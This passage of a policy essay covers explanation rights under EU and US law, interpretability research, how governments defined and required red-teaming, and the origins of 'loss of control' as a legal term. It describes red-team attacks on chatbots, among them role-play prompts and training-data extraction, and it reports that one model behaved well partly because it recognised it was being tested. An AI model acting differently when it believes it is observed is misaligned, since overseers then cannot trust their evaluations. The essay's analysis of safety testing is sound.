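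Wachter and colleagues based their case largely on where the word "explanation" appears. Article 22 requires safeguards that include human intervention, a chance to express one's point of view and a way to contest the decision. Recital 71, which isn't binding, has a similar list but adds the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". In *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale compared the two lists and called the result a "strange mishmash of texts" that could not firmly be said to mandate explanations. Wachter and colleagues also pointed out that an earlier draft of the law had included the right, which suggests that legislators left it out on purpose.

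They accused Goodman and Flaxman of failing to distinguish between the binding article, the non-binding recital and the duties to notify people. This is only partly fair. Goodman and Flaxman cited Recital 71 when discussing discrimination, correctly noting that it isn't law, and relied on Articles 13 and 14 for explanations. The weakest step in their argument was moving from information about a system's "logic" to an explanation of one person's result. Other legal scholars defended that step, arguing that Articles 13 to 15 amount to a right to explanation even though the GDPR never uses that label. *Explainability in AI Policies* (2023), a review of European, American and British policy texts, describes a continuing debate between experts who saw the provisions as a workable framework for transparency and others who thought them too vague to apply.

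The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, settled much of this in February 2025. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Yet CK's credit score was good, as the legal blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out. According to the Maltese data protection authority, the IDPC, a ruling in Austria had already found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least to justify withholding it. The Austrian court responsible for enforcing that ruling then asked the CJEU what the company had to do.

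In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that a person in CK's position can demand an explanation of the decision. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that the company must describe the "procedure and principles" so that people can understand which of their data it used. The explanation must also allow them to challenge the result. Handing over the algorithm wouldn't be enough, since hardly anyone could understand it. The court suggested in its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), that a company might tell people how far different data would have changed the outcome. This is the counterfactual method from the loan example. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs both sides' interests, as Data Protection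 Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* summarises.

The judgment went further than Wachter and colleagues had expected. They had concluded that Article 15, the right of access, covered only the general workings of a system, but the court used it to require an explanation of the individual result. Goodman and Flaxman had claimed more in 2016 than the text clearly supported, but their description is now close to the law. Still, a rejected customer can demand only the reason for a decision, not an account of how the system calculated it. The bank in the loan example could largely comply by listing the data it used and mentioning the €4,000 figure in its letter. The applicant would then learn that the bank had used the date of the move, but not that the date had added six points to the estimate.

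Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some cases that the GDPR misses. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, notes that automated systems may either replace a human decision-maker or support one. Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so a bank might hope to avoid it by having an employee approve each loan refusal. Article 86 applies when a decision based on the output of a high-risk system, such as one for credit scoring, significantly affects someone. That person can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The bank would have to disclose, for instance, whether its employee could overrule the score, but the article does not require it to explain what happens inside the network.

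American lending law also requires only reasons. Under the rules that implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns someone down must give the specific main reasons, and these must be factors it really considered. The official commentary adds that the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, gives the impression that the law requires more. It calls the inability to see inside models "literally a legal blocker" in areas such as mortgage assessment, where the law requires explainable decisions. A lender that uses a complex network has a narrower legal problem, because it must be sure that the reasons in its letter are the ones that led to the denial.

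Interpretability research could help with that problem. If researchers found R inside the bank's network, the bank would know that a letter mentioning only debt was incomplete, and a regulator would know to look for discrimination. But someone would still have to turn the finding into a sentence that a customer can understand and dispute, because a list of the network's internal features would be as useless to CK as the algorithm was. Many credit models are simple formulas, and the lender already knows how they work. In those cases, the obstacles are secrecy and the need to explain the formula in plain language.

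### Two definitions the other way round

In January 2023 NIST, the American standards agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The framework defines "explainability" as a representation of the mechanisms behind a system's operation, and "interpretability" as the meaning of the system's output in the context of its purpose. Many AI researchers have since come to use the two terms nearly the other way round.

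| | What happens inside the system | An account that a person can use |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that Lipton reviewed in 2016 | Interpretability | Interpretability |
| NIST framework, 2023 | Explainability | Interpretability |
| Common research usage now | Interpretability | Explainability |

NIST's usage had a basis in psychological research on how people make sense of information, which a 2021 NIST report had used to draw the same distinction. In that research, explaining a calculation means describing its steps, and interpreting it means understanding what the answer means for one's own decision. For the refused loan, NIST's "explainability" would cover how the network arrived at 14%, and its "interpretability" would cover why 14% meant a refusal and what the applicant should make of it. Article 13 of the AI Act has a similar usage, requiring high-risk systems to be transparent enough for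 the organisations using them to "interpret" the output.

The NIST framework is voluntary, so its definitions bind no one, but they do make vendors' promises harder to understand. A vendor that follows NIST can truthfully advertise an "interpretable" product if its screen shows a loan officer what each score means. A buyer who knows the word from Anthropic's research might expect someone to have examined the network's internal workings. NIST itself has to work with both meanings, because in July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan gave its AI centre, CAISI, a role in research on "interpretability", meaning the study of how models work inside.

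### "Resolved"

Before Casado made the claim about the black box to the Senate, Andreessen Horowitz had made it to President Biden in a letter published on 3 November 2023. The signatories included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen. The letter noted that advocates of safety guidelines often allude to the "black box" nature of AI models, then asserted that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The firm put the same sentence in its written evidence to a House of Lords committee investigating large language models, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Casado told the Senate that the advances had "solved" the problem, and all three documents concluded that this ensured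 the "integrity" of open-source models.

The firm used the claim to extend an argument for open-source software to AI models. Casado wrote that thousands or even millions of people "pore over each line" of open code, so they find its flaws sooner. This works for ordinary programs because a programmer wrote each line to do something and another programmer can read it. A company that releases an AI model mainly releases billions of numbers produced by training. Anyone can inspect the numbers, but no line among them shows what the model will do if someone asks for help with a cyberattack. The case for open code extends to open models only if people can read those numbers, and the "resolved" sentence implied that they could.

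Researchers could not interpret a network's internal activity because of what they call superposition. A network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so most neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things. In October 2023 Anthropic's researchers had reported progress with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates this mixed activity into "features" a person is more likely to recognise. They had tested it on a language model with only one layer, far smaller than any commercial chatbot. In its statements, the firm did not identify this work or any other as the advance it meant.

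Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, called the claim "massively against the scientific consensus". *Lies and deception* (Lovely and Hashim, 2024), an article on the firm's later campaign against California's SB 1047, quotes the remark. Nanda also thought that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the claim was false, and that it was too far from the truth to be a reasonable misreading.

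By June 2024 Casado had conceded that the statement wasn't true. Carmack called it "clearly incorrect" and admitted that he hadn't proofread the letter and didn't care much about the issue. These admissions reached fewer people than the claim had. Lovely and Hashim found that Casado still had the letter pinned to the top of his social media page months after retracting that part of it. Yudkowsky and Soares knew of no attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government, though they want governments to halt the development of superhuman AI and so have reason to stress how little people understand it.

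In May 2024, when Anthropic announced that it had found millions of features in one of its commercial models, some alignment researchers argued over whether their own field's publicity had contributed to the confusion. A critic complained that headline claims about "interpretable features" encouraged people in government to think that someone had solved the problem, and suggested that researchers should write defensively. Others answered that Anthropic's team had always been open about how much remained to be done, and blamed the venture capitalists.

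The May 2024 announcement can't have caused a letter from the previous November. The October 2023 work could have, because Anthropic publicised it with the remark that the main obstacle to interpreting large models was now engineering rather than science. An investor who read only that remark might have come away too optimistic. But a reader would have had to ignore the rest of the announcement, and the size of the model, to conclude that researchers had overcome that obstacle. The translators therefore overclaimed, even if the researchers' publicity contributed.

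### Who believed it

The Lords committee doesn't appear to have accepted the claim. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) says in its chapter on the technology that people typically call the models' process a "black box" because nobody can always trace how an input leads to an output. The same chapter lists "interpreting black-box processes" among the difficulties that make it unclear how soon critical services should rely on these models. The committee cited evidence from the charity Sense about Science for its description of the black box. It used Andreessen Horowitz's evidence on other topics, including commercial rivalry between countries, market power and the danger that large companies would capture their regulators.

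The committee also gave the firm some of what it wanted, recommending that new rules not stifle low-risk providers of openly available models. It based this recommendation on the benefits of competition for British business, so the committee could have reached it without the sentence about the black box.

In the United States, the letter to Biden came four days after the president had signed Executive Order 14110, so it can't have shaped the order. The Senate had more opportunity to use the claim, but five months after Casado's statement, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, which had organised the forums and invited the statement, still treated the problem as open. In its May 2024 roadmap, the group wrote that some people call AI systems "black boxes" and that this raised questions about whether companies were obeying existing laws. Where the law requires a clear understanding of how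 an automated system operates, the senators thought, opacity "may be unacceptable". They encouraged committees to explore "if and when an explainability requirement may be necessary", and included explainability among the research topics they recommended for federal funding.

The claim therefore seems to have changed no law or recommendation. Although it was false, the governments that received it also heard from many other witnesses, who gave them competing statements on this basic matter of fact.

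### Why officials want to see inside

Officials have worried about opacity for different reasons, so a remedy that satisfies one may do little for another. The senators mostly wanted regulators to have enough information to enforce existing law. In the AI Action Plan, the White House was more concerned with military and intelligence uses. It described the inner workings of the most capable systems as "poorly understood", and said that experts often can't explain why a model produced a specific output. This makes models hard to predict, and therefore hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The White House recommended a research programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A counterfactual letter that might satisfy a European court would not help a commander who needs to know how a system will behave in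 conditions it hasn't encountered before.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later helped draft the plan, had criticised the Senate's wording in *On AI "Black Boxes"* in 2024. He compared neural networks, whose parts develop through training without anyone designing them, to markets and living things, whose order also emerges without a planner. Such systems arrive at what works, whether or not people can understand it. Ball expected researchers to make networks fairly predictable, but suspected that some of what the networks contain has no explanation a person could grasp. Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, had raised the possibility that very rare features make up most of a network and might stay out of reach, like the dark matter that astronomers can't observe directly.

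Ball concluded that rules that require "perfect explainability" won't age well. That is probably right, but the senators had suggested explainability requirements only for particular high-risk uses, and only if necessary; they had not asked for perfection. European law avoids the problem differently, because a company can tell a customer which data affected a decision and what would have changed it, even if nobody ever deciphers the rest of the network.

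Amodei also opposed a mandate, for a more practical reason. His essay compares the goal of interpretability to an MRI scan that could reveal a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users trick it. Amodei wrote that the technique was so undeveloped in 2025 that "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He preferred a law requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Anthropic would gain from such rules, since it does more of this research than most of its competitors and hopes to sell explanations to industries that need them. His point about drafting still holds, because nobody can check whether a developer understands its model.

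### The opposite overclaim

Amodei also wrote that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Journalists and politicians often shorten this to "nobody understands AI". *If we don't understand AI, how can we build it?*, a blog post from SignalFire, another venture capital firm, says this creates an odd picture in which the people who improve the models say they don't know how the models work. It adds that the harshest critics of language models often insist that people do understand them.

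Part of the disagreement is about what counts as understanding. Engineers know how they train a network and can measure every number inside it exactly, as Ball pointed out. They can also change any of those numbers and see what happens, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. For this reason, some researchers call networks "white boxes". But engineers mostly lack a description, in terms a person can follow, of how the numbers produce a particular answer. Nanda, who had firmly rejected the claim that the black box was open, told the podcast host Wiblin in 2025 that neural networks are "only kind of a black box".

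The phrase "black box" also covers secrecy. Goodman and Flaxman list three barriers that can make an algorithm opaque, taken from the sociologist Jenna Burrell. A company may conceal how the algorithm works, the public may lack the technical knowledge to follow it, or the mathematics may not match the way people reason. Only the last is a problem for interpretability research. CK, the phone customer in the Austrian case, faced the first, because Dun & Bradstreet had declined to say more about its scoring, citing trade secrecy. Legal scholars who warned of a "black box society" in the 2010s were also as worried about secrecy as about mathematics.

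In a 2026 lecture, Alondra Nelson, the former White House official who had argued for a broad definition of AI safety, drew on this ambiguity to criticize the industry. According to the forum post *When the "Black Box Problem" Becomes the Default Message*, Nelson argued that AI companies blur the line between what nobody can know and what they know but don't publish. The post's examples of what companies don't publish include internal research, red-team findings and internal monitoring logs. Companies also tend to publish a model's safety documentation on the day they release the model, when it is too late for outside comment. A legislator who hears that AI is a mystery even to its makers may not think to ask for any of this material.

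The post says that the blurring "seems" intentional, which would be hard to prove. Nelson's distinction is useful whether or not the blurring was intentional. A regulator can compel a company to hand over its test results, but not an understanding it doesn't have. Andreessen Horowitz's overclaim suggested that no action was necessary, and "nobody understands AI", taken literally, can suggest that no action is possible. The second statement is much closer to the truth about large models, and it misleads mainly when people take it to mean that companies have nothing more to disclose.

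### Interpretability in 2026

Researchers can now find some of the concepts inside a large model, trace how a few of them interact, and change the model's behaviour by adjusting them. A demonstration from late 2024 shows this work at its best. At the time, many language models wrongly said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, looked inside a small model from Meta as it answered and found strong activity in places associated with dates, Bible verses and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Read as a date or a Bible verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but noted in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* that the same error would have been trivial to fix in a five-line program.

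Larger models have yielded similar results. Amodei describes a "circuit" in one of Anthropic's models that answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with one for "capital" to produce "Austin". Anthropic's team found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei believes that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. The features researchers have found also leave a lot out. In 2024 OpenAI's researchers replaced part of GPT-4's internal activity with a version rebuilt from the features they had found, and the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

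*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a survey by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities, finds unsolved problems in all three stages of the task: splitting a network into parts, describing what each part does and checking that the description is right. The checking matters for policy because an account of a model's internals can be as mistaken as any other explanation. A regulator who accepted such an account without a test would be relying on another post-hoc reason.

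Nanda's team at Google DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders in March 2025, after a much simpler method proved better at detecting harmful requests. In an interview with 80,000 Hours later that year, Nanda said the hope of fully understanding a model hadn't worked out, and that he didn't expect interpretability to provide the robust guarantees some people want from it. He still thought it could help people decide which models to trust, and developers have begun to use it this way. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers suppressed features connected with recognizing that a scenario was artificial, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. This showed that its good behavior in the tests had depended partly on recognizing them as tests, which its answers alone might not have revealed.

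As of 2026, interpretability is a diagnostic tool that sometimes finds faults other tests miss. It can't yet fully explain how the most capable models reach their answers, or show that they have no hidden goals. In a 2025 essay, Amodei set Anthropic the target of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. He was willing to bet on a sophisticated and reliable "MRI" for AI models within five to ten years, but worried that far more powerful systems might arrive first.

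## What did governments ask for when they asked for red-teaming?

Regulators who can't see inside a model have to judge it mainly by its behaviour. One way to do that is red-teaming, in which testers act as adversaries to find failures. In 2023 it became the best-known safety test in American AI policy. Soldiers and computer security specialists had used it for decades on problems where people mostly agreed about what a successful attack was, but people often disagreed about what counted as a successful attack on a chatbot.

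### From war games to chatbots

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reports that by the 1960s the US military was using the term "red team" for groups that modelled how the Soviet Union would behave, with a "blue team" representing the United States. A military red team succeeds by exposing a weakness in a plan. If it finds none, commanders learn only that the plan survived the moves the team thought of.

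Computer security specialists gave the practice a more concrete target. CSET describes professional attackers trying to get into a building or a network while a blue team tries to keep them out. Success is usually easy to recognise, because the attackers either reach the protected files or don't. A failed attempt shows that these people couldn't get in with the time and methods they had. Feffer and colleagues cite a warning from earlier writers that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that organisations which treat it as one may hear less about their weaknesses.

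Two papers from 2022 applied red-teaming to language models. In one, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues used one model to write test questions for a chatbot and a classifier (a program trained to sort text) to flag offensive replies. The method found replies that insulted particular groups, gave out personal contact details or revealed private training data. But if the classifier flagged nothing, that meant only that no reply resembled the kinds of offence in its training data.

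*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) used people instead. The researchers asked 324 American crowdworkers to get a chatbot "to say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", and collected 38,961 attacks. After each conversation, the workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. The researchers did not define "harmful" because they considered it complex and subjective. About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and some used the same template repeatedly, probably because most of them were paid per task.

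Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged gaps in their exercise. They had trained the models partly on computer code, yet they saw no attacks that asked for malicious code. Their staff found that a model trained to be harmless would produce offensive text when asked to play a malevolent character, an attack missing from the data they released. They also weren't sure that the crowdworkers knew enough chemistry to tell whether instructions for a drug or a bomb would work. A low score could therefore mean that the model was safe, or that the testers lacked the knowledge to attack it well. The paper ended with open questions, including who should do red-teaming and what counts as success.

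### The public exercise at DEF CON

In August 2023 the White House co-hosted a red-teaming competition at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. The organisers counted about 2,200 participants and more than 17,000 conversations with eight models from different companies. According to CSET, the challenges ranged from getting a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem to making it reveal a fake credit card number. Bloomberg reported that one student got a model to state that 9 + 10 = 21 by calling it an inside joke. The organisers concluded that many successful tactics, such as asking the model to play a role, were hard to tell apart from ordinary use.

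The exercise was the largest of its kind so far. Majumdar and colleagues note that less than a year earlier, when ChatGPT came out, few people in AI had heard of red-teaming unless they had worked in the military or cybersecurity. But participants had less than an hour per session. Feffer and colleagues found that testers in short sessions tend to try the harms that are easiest to produce, so harder attacks may go untested.

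CSET pointed out that participants in a red-teaming event at a hacker conference did little hacking. They typed requests into a chat window, which is closer to stress-testing a program than to breaking into one. Nobody tried to steal a model or tamper with its training data, as a real attacker might. "Red-teaming" had therefore come to cover failures that a security team would never have looked for, such as wrong sums and offensive remarks, while for many people its methods had narrowed to writing clever prompts. CSET still thought the event was a good way to teach the public why AI needs testing.

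### The definition and duties in Executive Order 14110

Eleven weeks after DEF CON, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order (Federal Register, 2023) defines AI red-teaming as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in an AI system. The flaws include "harmful or discriminatory outputs", unforeseen or undesirable behaviour, and risks of misuse. According to the order, the testing "often" takes place in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers, and is "most often" performed by dedicated teams using adversarial methods. Because the words "often" and "most often" make these conditions optional, almost any organised search for faults would fit the definition, even one by a developer's own staff that used no adversarial methods.

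The order attached three main duties to the term:

- NIST had 270 days to issue guidelines that would enable developers to carry out red-teaming tests.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing potential "dual-use foundation models". The reports had to include the results of red-team tests based on NIST's guidance, and what the company had done to improve them.
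- Until that guidance existed, companies had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

The word "any" made the interim duty much weaker than it sounds, because companies had to report their tests but these provisions did not oblige them to run any. A company that had never checked whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon had nothing to report. The reporting provisions also set no consequence for a bad result, such as a delay to the model's release. Discriminatory outputs are in the definition but not in the interim list of subjects.

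In its fact sheet, the White House described the order more ambitiously, promising standards for "extensive red-team testing to ensure safety before public release". No test can ensure safety, and the order mentions only guidelines to "enable" the deployment of safe systems. Specialists still repeated the stronger wording. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a white paper from a workshop held that February, quotes the fact sheet's sentence as something the order calls for.

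### What the definition left out

At the Carnegie Mellon workshop, computer scientist Hoda Heidari welcomed the mention of a specific testing method in a major policy document but said significant questions remained about what red-teaming involves and what role it could play in regulation. Feffer and colleagues, including Heidari, made the same case at greater length. The order doesn't specify which risks red-teaming can be expected to catch, who should take part besides the developer, what resources they need, or how to report and manage the problems they find. The white paper and the article rest largely on the same research, so they count as one criticism.

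That research covered six exercises, including the tests of GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and Anthropic's Claude 2, and the event at DEF CON. All six found problematic behaviour, and none led a developer to withhold its model. The developers may have fixed the faults first, but the published accounts often gave too little detail to tell. The testers published examples of what they had found in only three cases, and never disclosed the full cost. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have done much more in private.

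The research literature was no more uniform. Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 papers on red-teaming and related attacks by the kind of risk they studied. Of these, 69 covered risks whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech. Only 19 focused on outputs that the reviewers considered unacceptable in any context, such as leaked private data. A regulator who reads that a red team found "no harmful outputs" would therefore need to know what the team counted as harmful. Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater".

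When NIST requested public comments, even companies with red-teaming experience asked it for concrete guidance. Some respondents, including OpenAI and Mozilla, recommended evaluating both the model and the system around it, which might include a search engine, a company's files or other software.

In its account of its own December 2024 workshop, CSET (2025) raised a different problem. It observed that people often use "red-teaming" interchangeably with "capability elicitation", which means testing a system to learn what it can do. The two can give different results for the same model. One model may be easy to trick but have too little knowledge of biology to be dangerous. Another may have extensive knowledge and nearly always refuse to share it, but that protection is lost if someone steals the model and removes its safeguards.

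The Commerce Department used both meanings in September 2024, when it proposed permanent reporting rules. The press release, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), described red-teaming as "testing for dangerous capabilities". The proposed rule copied the order's definition almost word for word, including the part about discriminatory outputs. A journalist working from the press release would therefore have described a narrower practice than the rule covered.

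CSET's most important objection is that people treat red-teaming as a guarantee of safety when it is only an indicator. When a company promises to "red-team this AI model for safety", it is promising to look for weaknesses, but listeners often take it to mean that the model will be safe afterwards. Red-teaming can prove that a model has a weakness but not that it has none, and someone still has to fix the weaknesses it finds.

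Computer security has customs for making sure that someone acts on what testers find. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) describes duties on both sides. The organisation under test gives good-faith testers reasonable legal protection and keeps them informed, and the testers report what they find. AI red teams often have no such arrangement. Feffer and colleagues found that developers' public responses to attack research were muted, and that most of the vulnerabilities persisted. In a rare exception, researchers told OpenAI that they could extract some of ChatGPT's training data and published their paper 90 days later. OpenAI changed ChatGPT only after the paper was published.

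### The case for a loose definition

Some vagueness was reasonable in 2023. CSET acknowledges that ambiguity "should be expected" in a developing practice, and that terms from cybersecurity don't fit AI systems perfectly. Biden's order left the details to NIST, which could revise its guidelines without a new order. A fixed procedure written that year would probably have been about chatbots, and a poor fit for the AI agents that followed.

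Testers also need room to improvise, because someone who only works through a checklist won't find a failure that its writers didn't imagine. Ganguli and colleagues kept their instructions open to encourage creativity, though they admitted they didn't know how to strike the right balance. Even the critics found red-teaming valuable, because in all six of their cases it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

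This is a good defence of a flexible method, but not of leaving the report's contents equally open. The order could have let testers attack a model however they liked while requiring companies to disclose who the testers were, how long they had and what they tried.

### Two developers that both "red-teamed"

Two imaginary developers each tell a regulator that they have red-teamed a new model. Developer A gave 20 employees one day to make the model misbehave in any way they could think of. They held 200 conversations and found no serious failure. Developer B hired specialists in biology and computer security for six weeks and gave them two versions of the model, one with its safeguards and one without. The specialists found 12 serious failures. Developer B fixed 10, and the specialists confirmed that those attacks no longer worked.

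| What the regulator wants to know | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| What did the testers look for? | Whatever occurred to them | Specific threats in two fields |
| Could they recognise a dangerous answer? | Probably not in specialist subjects | Yes, in their own fields |
| What could the model do without safeguards? | Unknown | Tested in both fields |
| Did the repairs work? | There were none to check | 10 did, and 2 failures remain |
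| What is still unknown? | Almost everything about expert misuse | Bias, privacy, other fields and new attacks |

A regulator who simply counted failures would rank Developer A's model as the safer one, by 0 to 12. But a little arithmetic shows how weak A's clean result is. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still, at the usual 95% confidence level, be as high as about 3/*n*. For A's 200 conversations, that is

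3 ÷ 200 = 0.015, or 1.5%

At a rate of 1.5%, a service with a million conversations a day would have 15,000 failures daily. Even this limit applies only if the employees' conversations were a random sample of how people will use the model, which they weren't. The figure also doesn't measure what a determined biologist could get out of the model.

Both developers meet the order's definition. Under its interim reporting duty, Developer B would have had to report its results on biological weapons and software vulnerabilities. Developer A might have had nothing to report if none of its 200 conversations touched on the four listed subjects. This gap is realistic, since Feffer and colleagues found that crowdworkers and conference participants spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two companies' expert testing lasted six or seven months.

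A longer test by people with more expertise can still miss problems. A group of ordinary users might notice in an afternoon that the model gives worse advice to people who write in dialect, which B's biologists would have had no reason to check. The criteria that Heidari presented at Carnegie Mellon would let a regulator tell these cases apart. They require a developer to specify, among other things, which version it tested, what threat it tested for, who did the testing and with what resources, what would count as success, and who can verify the report.

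### What the government received

On Friday, 26 January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. The following Monday, the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that agencies had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers to report vital information, "especially AI safety test results". The announcement shows that the government had demanded the results, but it can't have received many of them after one weekend.

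By September the department had collected initial responses from major AI developers and computing providers, according to *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The public can't tell how many of those responses contained red-team results, or whether any described a serious failure, because the Defense Production Act keeps such information confidential unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence.

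Companies may have had few red-team results to report. In the proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024), the bureau estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds for models and computing clusters. It also said the threshold for models was above "all or virtually all models in use". The survey covered planned models as well, but a company can't report red-team results for a model it hasn't trained.

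The proposed rule would have required companies to notify the bureau every quarter of large training runs and computing clusters, including those planned for the next six months, and to answer its follow-up questions within 30 days. Because the Defense Production Act concerns industrial supply, the bureau justified asking for safety tests partly by arguing that military suppliers need reliable models. The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Three days later, Trump signed another order (Federal Register, 2025) directing officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's.

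The order therefore passes part of the outcome test, because it created a duty and companies had to answer a survey as a result. The definition of red-teaming probably contributed little to this. The interim duty depended on the order's list of dangerous subjects, and the proposed rule would also have covered "other information" about safety and reliability, whatever a company called its tests. If the order had said "safety testing" throughout, the government would probably have asked the same companies for much the same information.

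### Red-teaming after the order

The revocation did not withdraw the guidance that NIST had already published. In its July 2024 profile for generative AI, NIST calls red-teaming an evolving practice and distinguishes exercises by members of the public, by experts, by both together, and by people working with AI tools. Its more detailed guidelines on the misuse of dual-use models were still a draft when the order was revoked. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, an October 2025 proposal for public red-teaming, still referred to the NIST profile but found that the practice "lacks a coherent theoretical foundation". ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, have been working on a specification for red-teaming AI, which might eventually give regulators a common procedure to cite.

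European law goes further than Biden's order did. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk to evaluate them, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The term "red teaming" appears in Annex XI, as an example of adversarial testing that a company must describe in its technical documentation. A European regulator can therefore object that a company has not tested its model, whereas Biden's order let the government ask only for existing results. The EU's Code of Practice also addresses the problem of the one-day test by treating 20 business days as an indication of adequate time for most evaluations of systemic risk.

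In the United States, the term has had a more direct legal effect in Texas. Under the state's 2025 AI law, a company accused of a violation can defend itself by showing, among other things, that it discovered the violation through "adversarial testing or red-team testing". The law doesn't specify how much testing is enough, so Developer A's single day of testing might qualify if it uncovered the violation. Colorado's 2024 AI law had offered a similar defence, but tied the terms to how NIST defines or uses them.

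Bills in Congress have separated the subjects that Biden's definition combined. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department test advanced systems for catastrophic risks, using expert red teams among other methods. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, H.R. 6356, is mainly about discrimination and would require evaluations before deployment. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that bill alongside a 2026 discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers security testing of frontier models.

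The Trump administration returned to testing before release in June 2026, after Anthropic limited access to a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Executive Order 14409 calls for a "classified benchmarking process" to assess models' cyber capabilities, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. A benchmark normally scores every model on the same tasks so that officials can compare them, but it is less likely than a red team to find a weakness that nobody anticipated. Because this process is classified, outsiders can't check what it measures.

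Participation is voluntary. Alabama Public Radio's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause stating that the section doesn't authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance" or permitting scheme. Companies that take part give the government up to 30 days to examine a new model before they release it to other trusted partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft as having already submitted models to CAISI for security testing. The Congressional Research Service expects that participants may face more probing questions about their own red-teaming results. For participating companies only, officials can then compare those results with their own tests, which the January 2024 survey did not allow them to do.

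## How did "loss of control" and "scheming" become legal terms?

A law that makes companies report AI failures must describe in advance which failures count. Since 2025, American legislators have used "loss of control" for this purpose, and one bill also defines "scheming". Both terms come from research on AI systems that might escape human direction, but legislators have set very different thresholds for loss of control. Under one bill, a program that ignores a single instruction has produced a "loss-of-control scenario", while California's law doesn't require a loss of control to be reported as such until someone gets hurt.

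### Loss of control in research

The idea of losing control of machines is older than the field of AI safety. A footnote in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that Alan Turing raised the possibility of machines taking control and cited Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control events from public information, the founding literature of AI safety mostly treated loss of control as a threshold beyond which people could no longer control a sufficiently capable system, threatening human survival.

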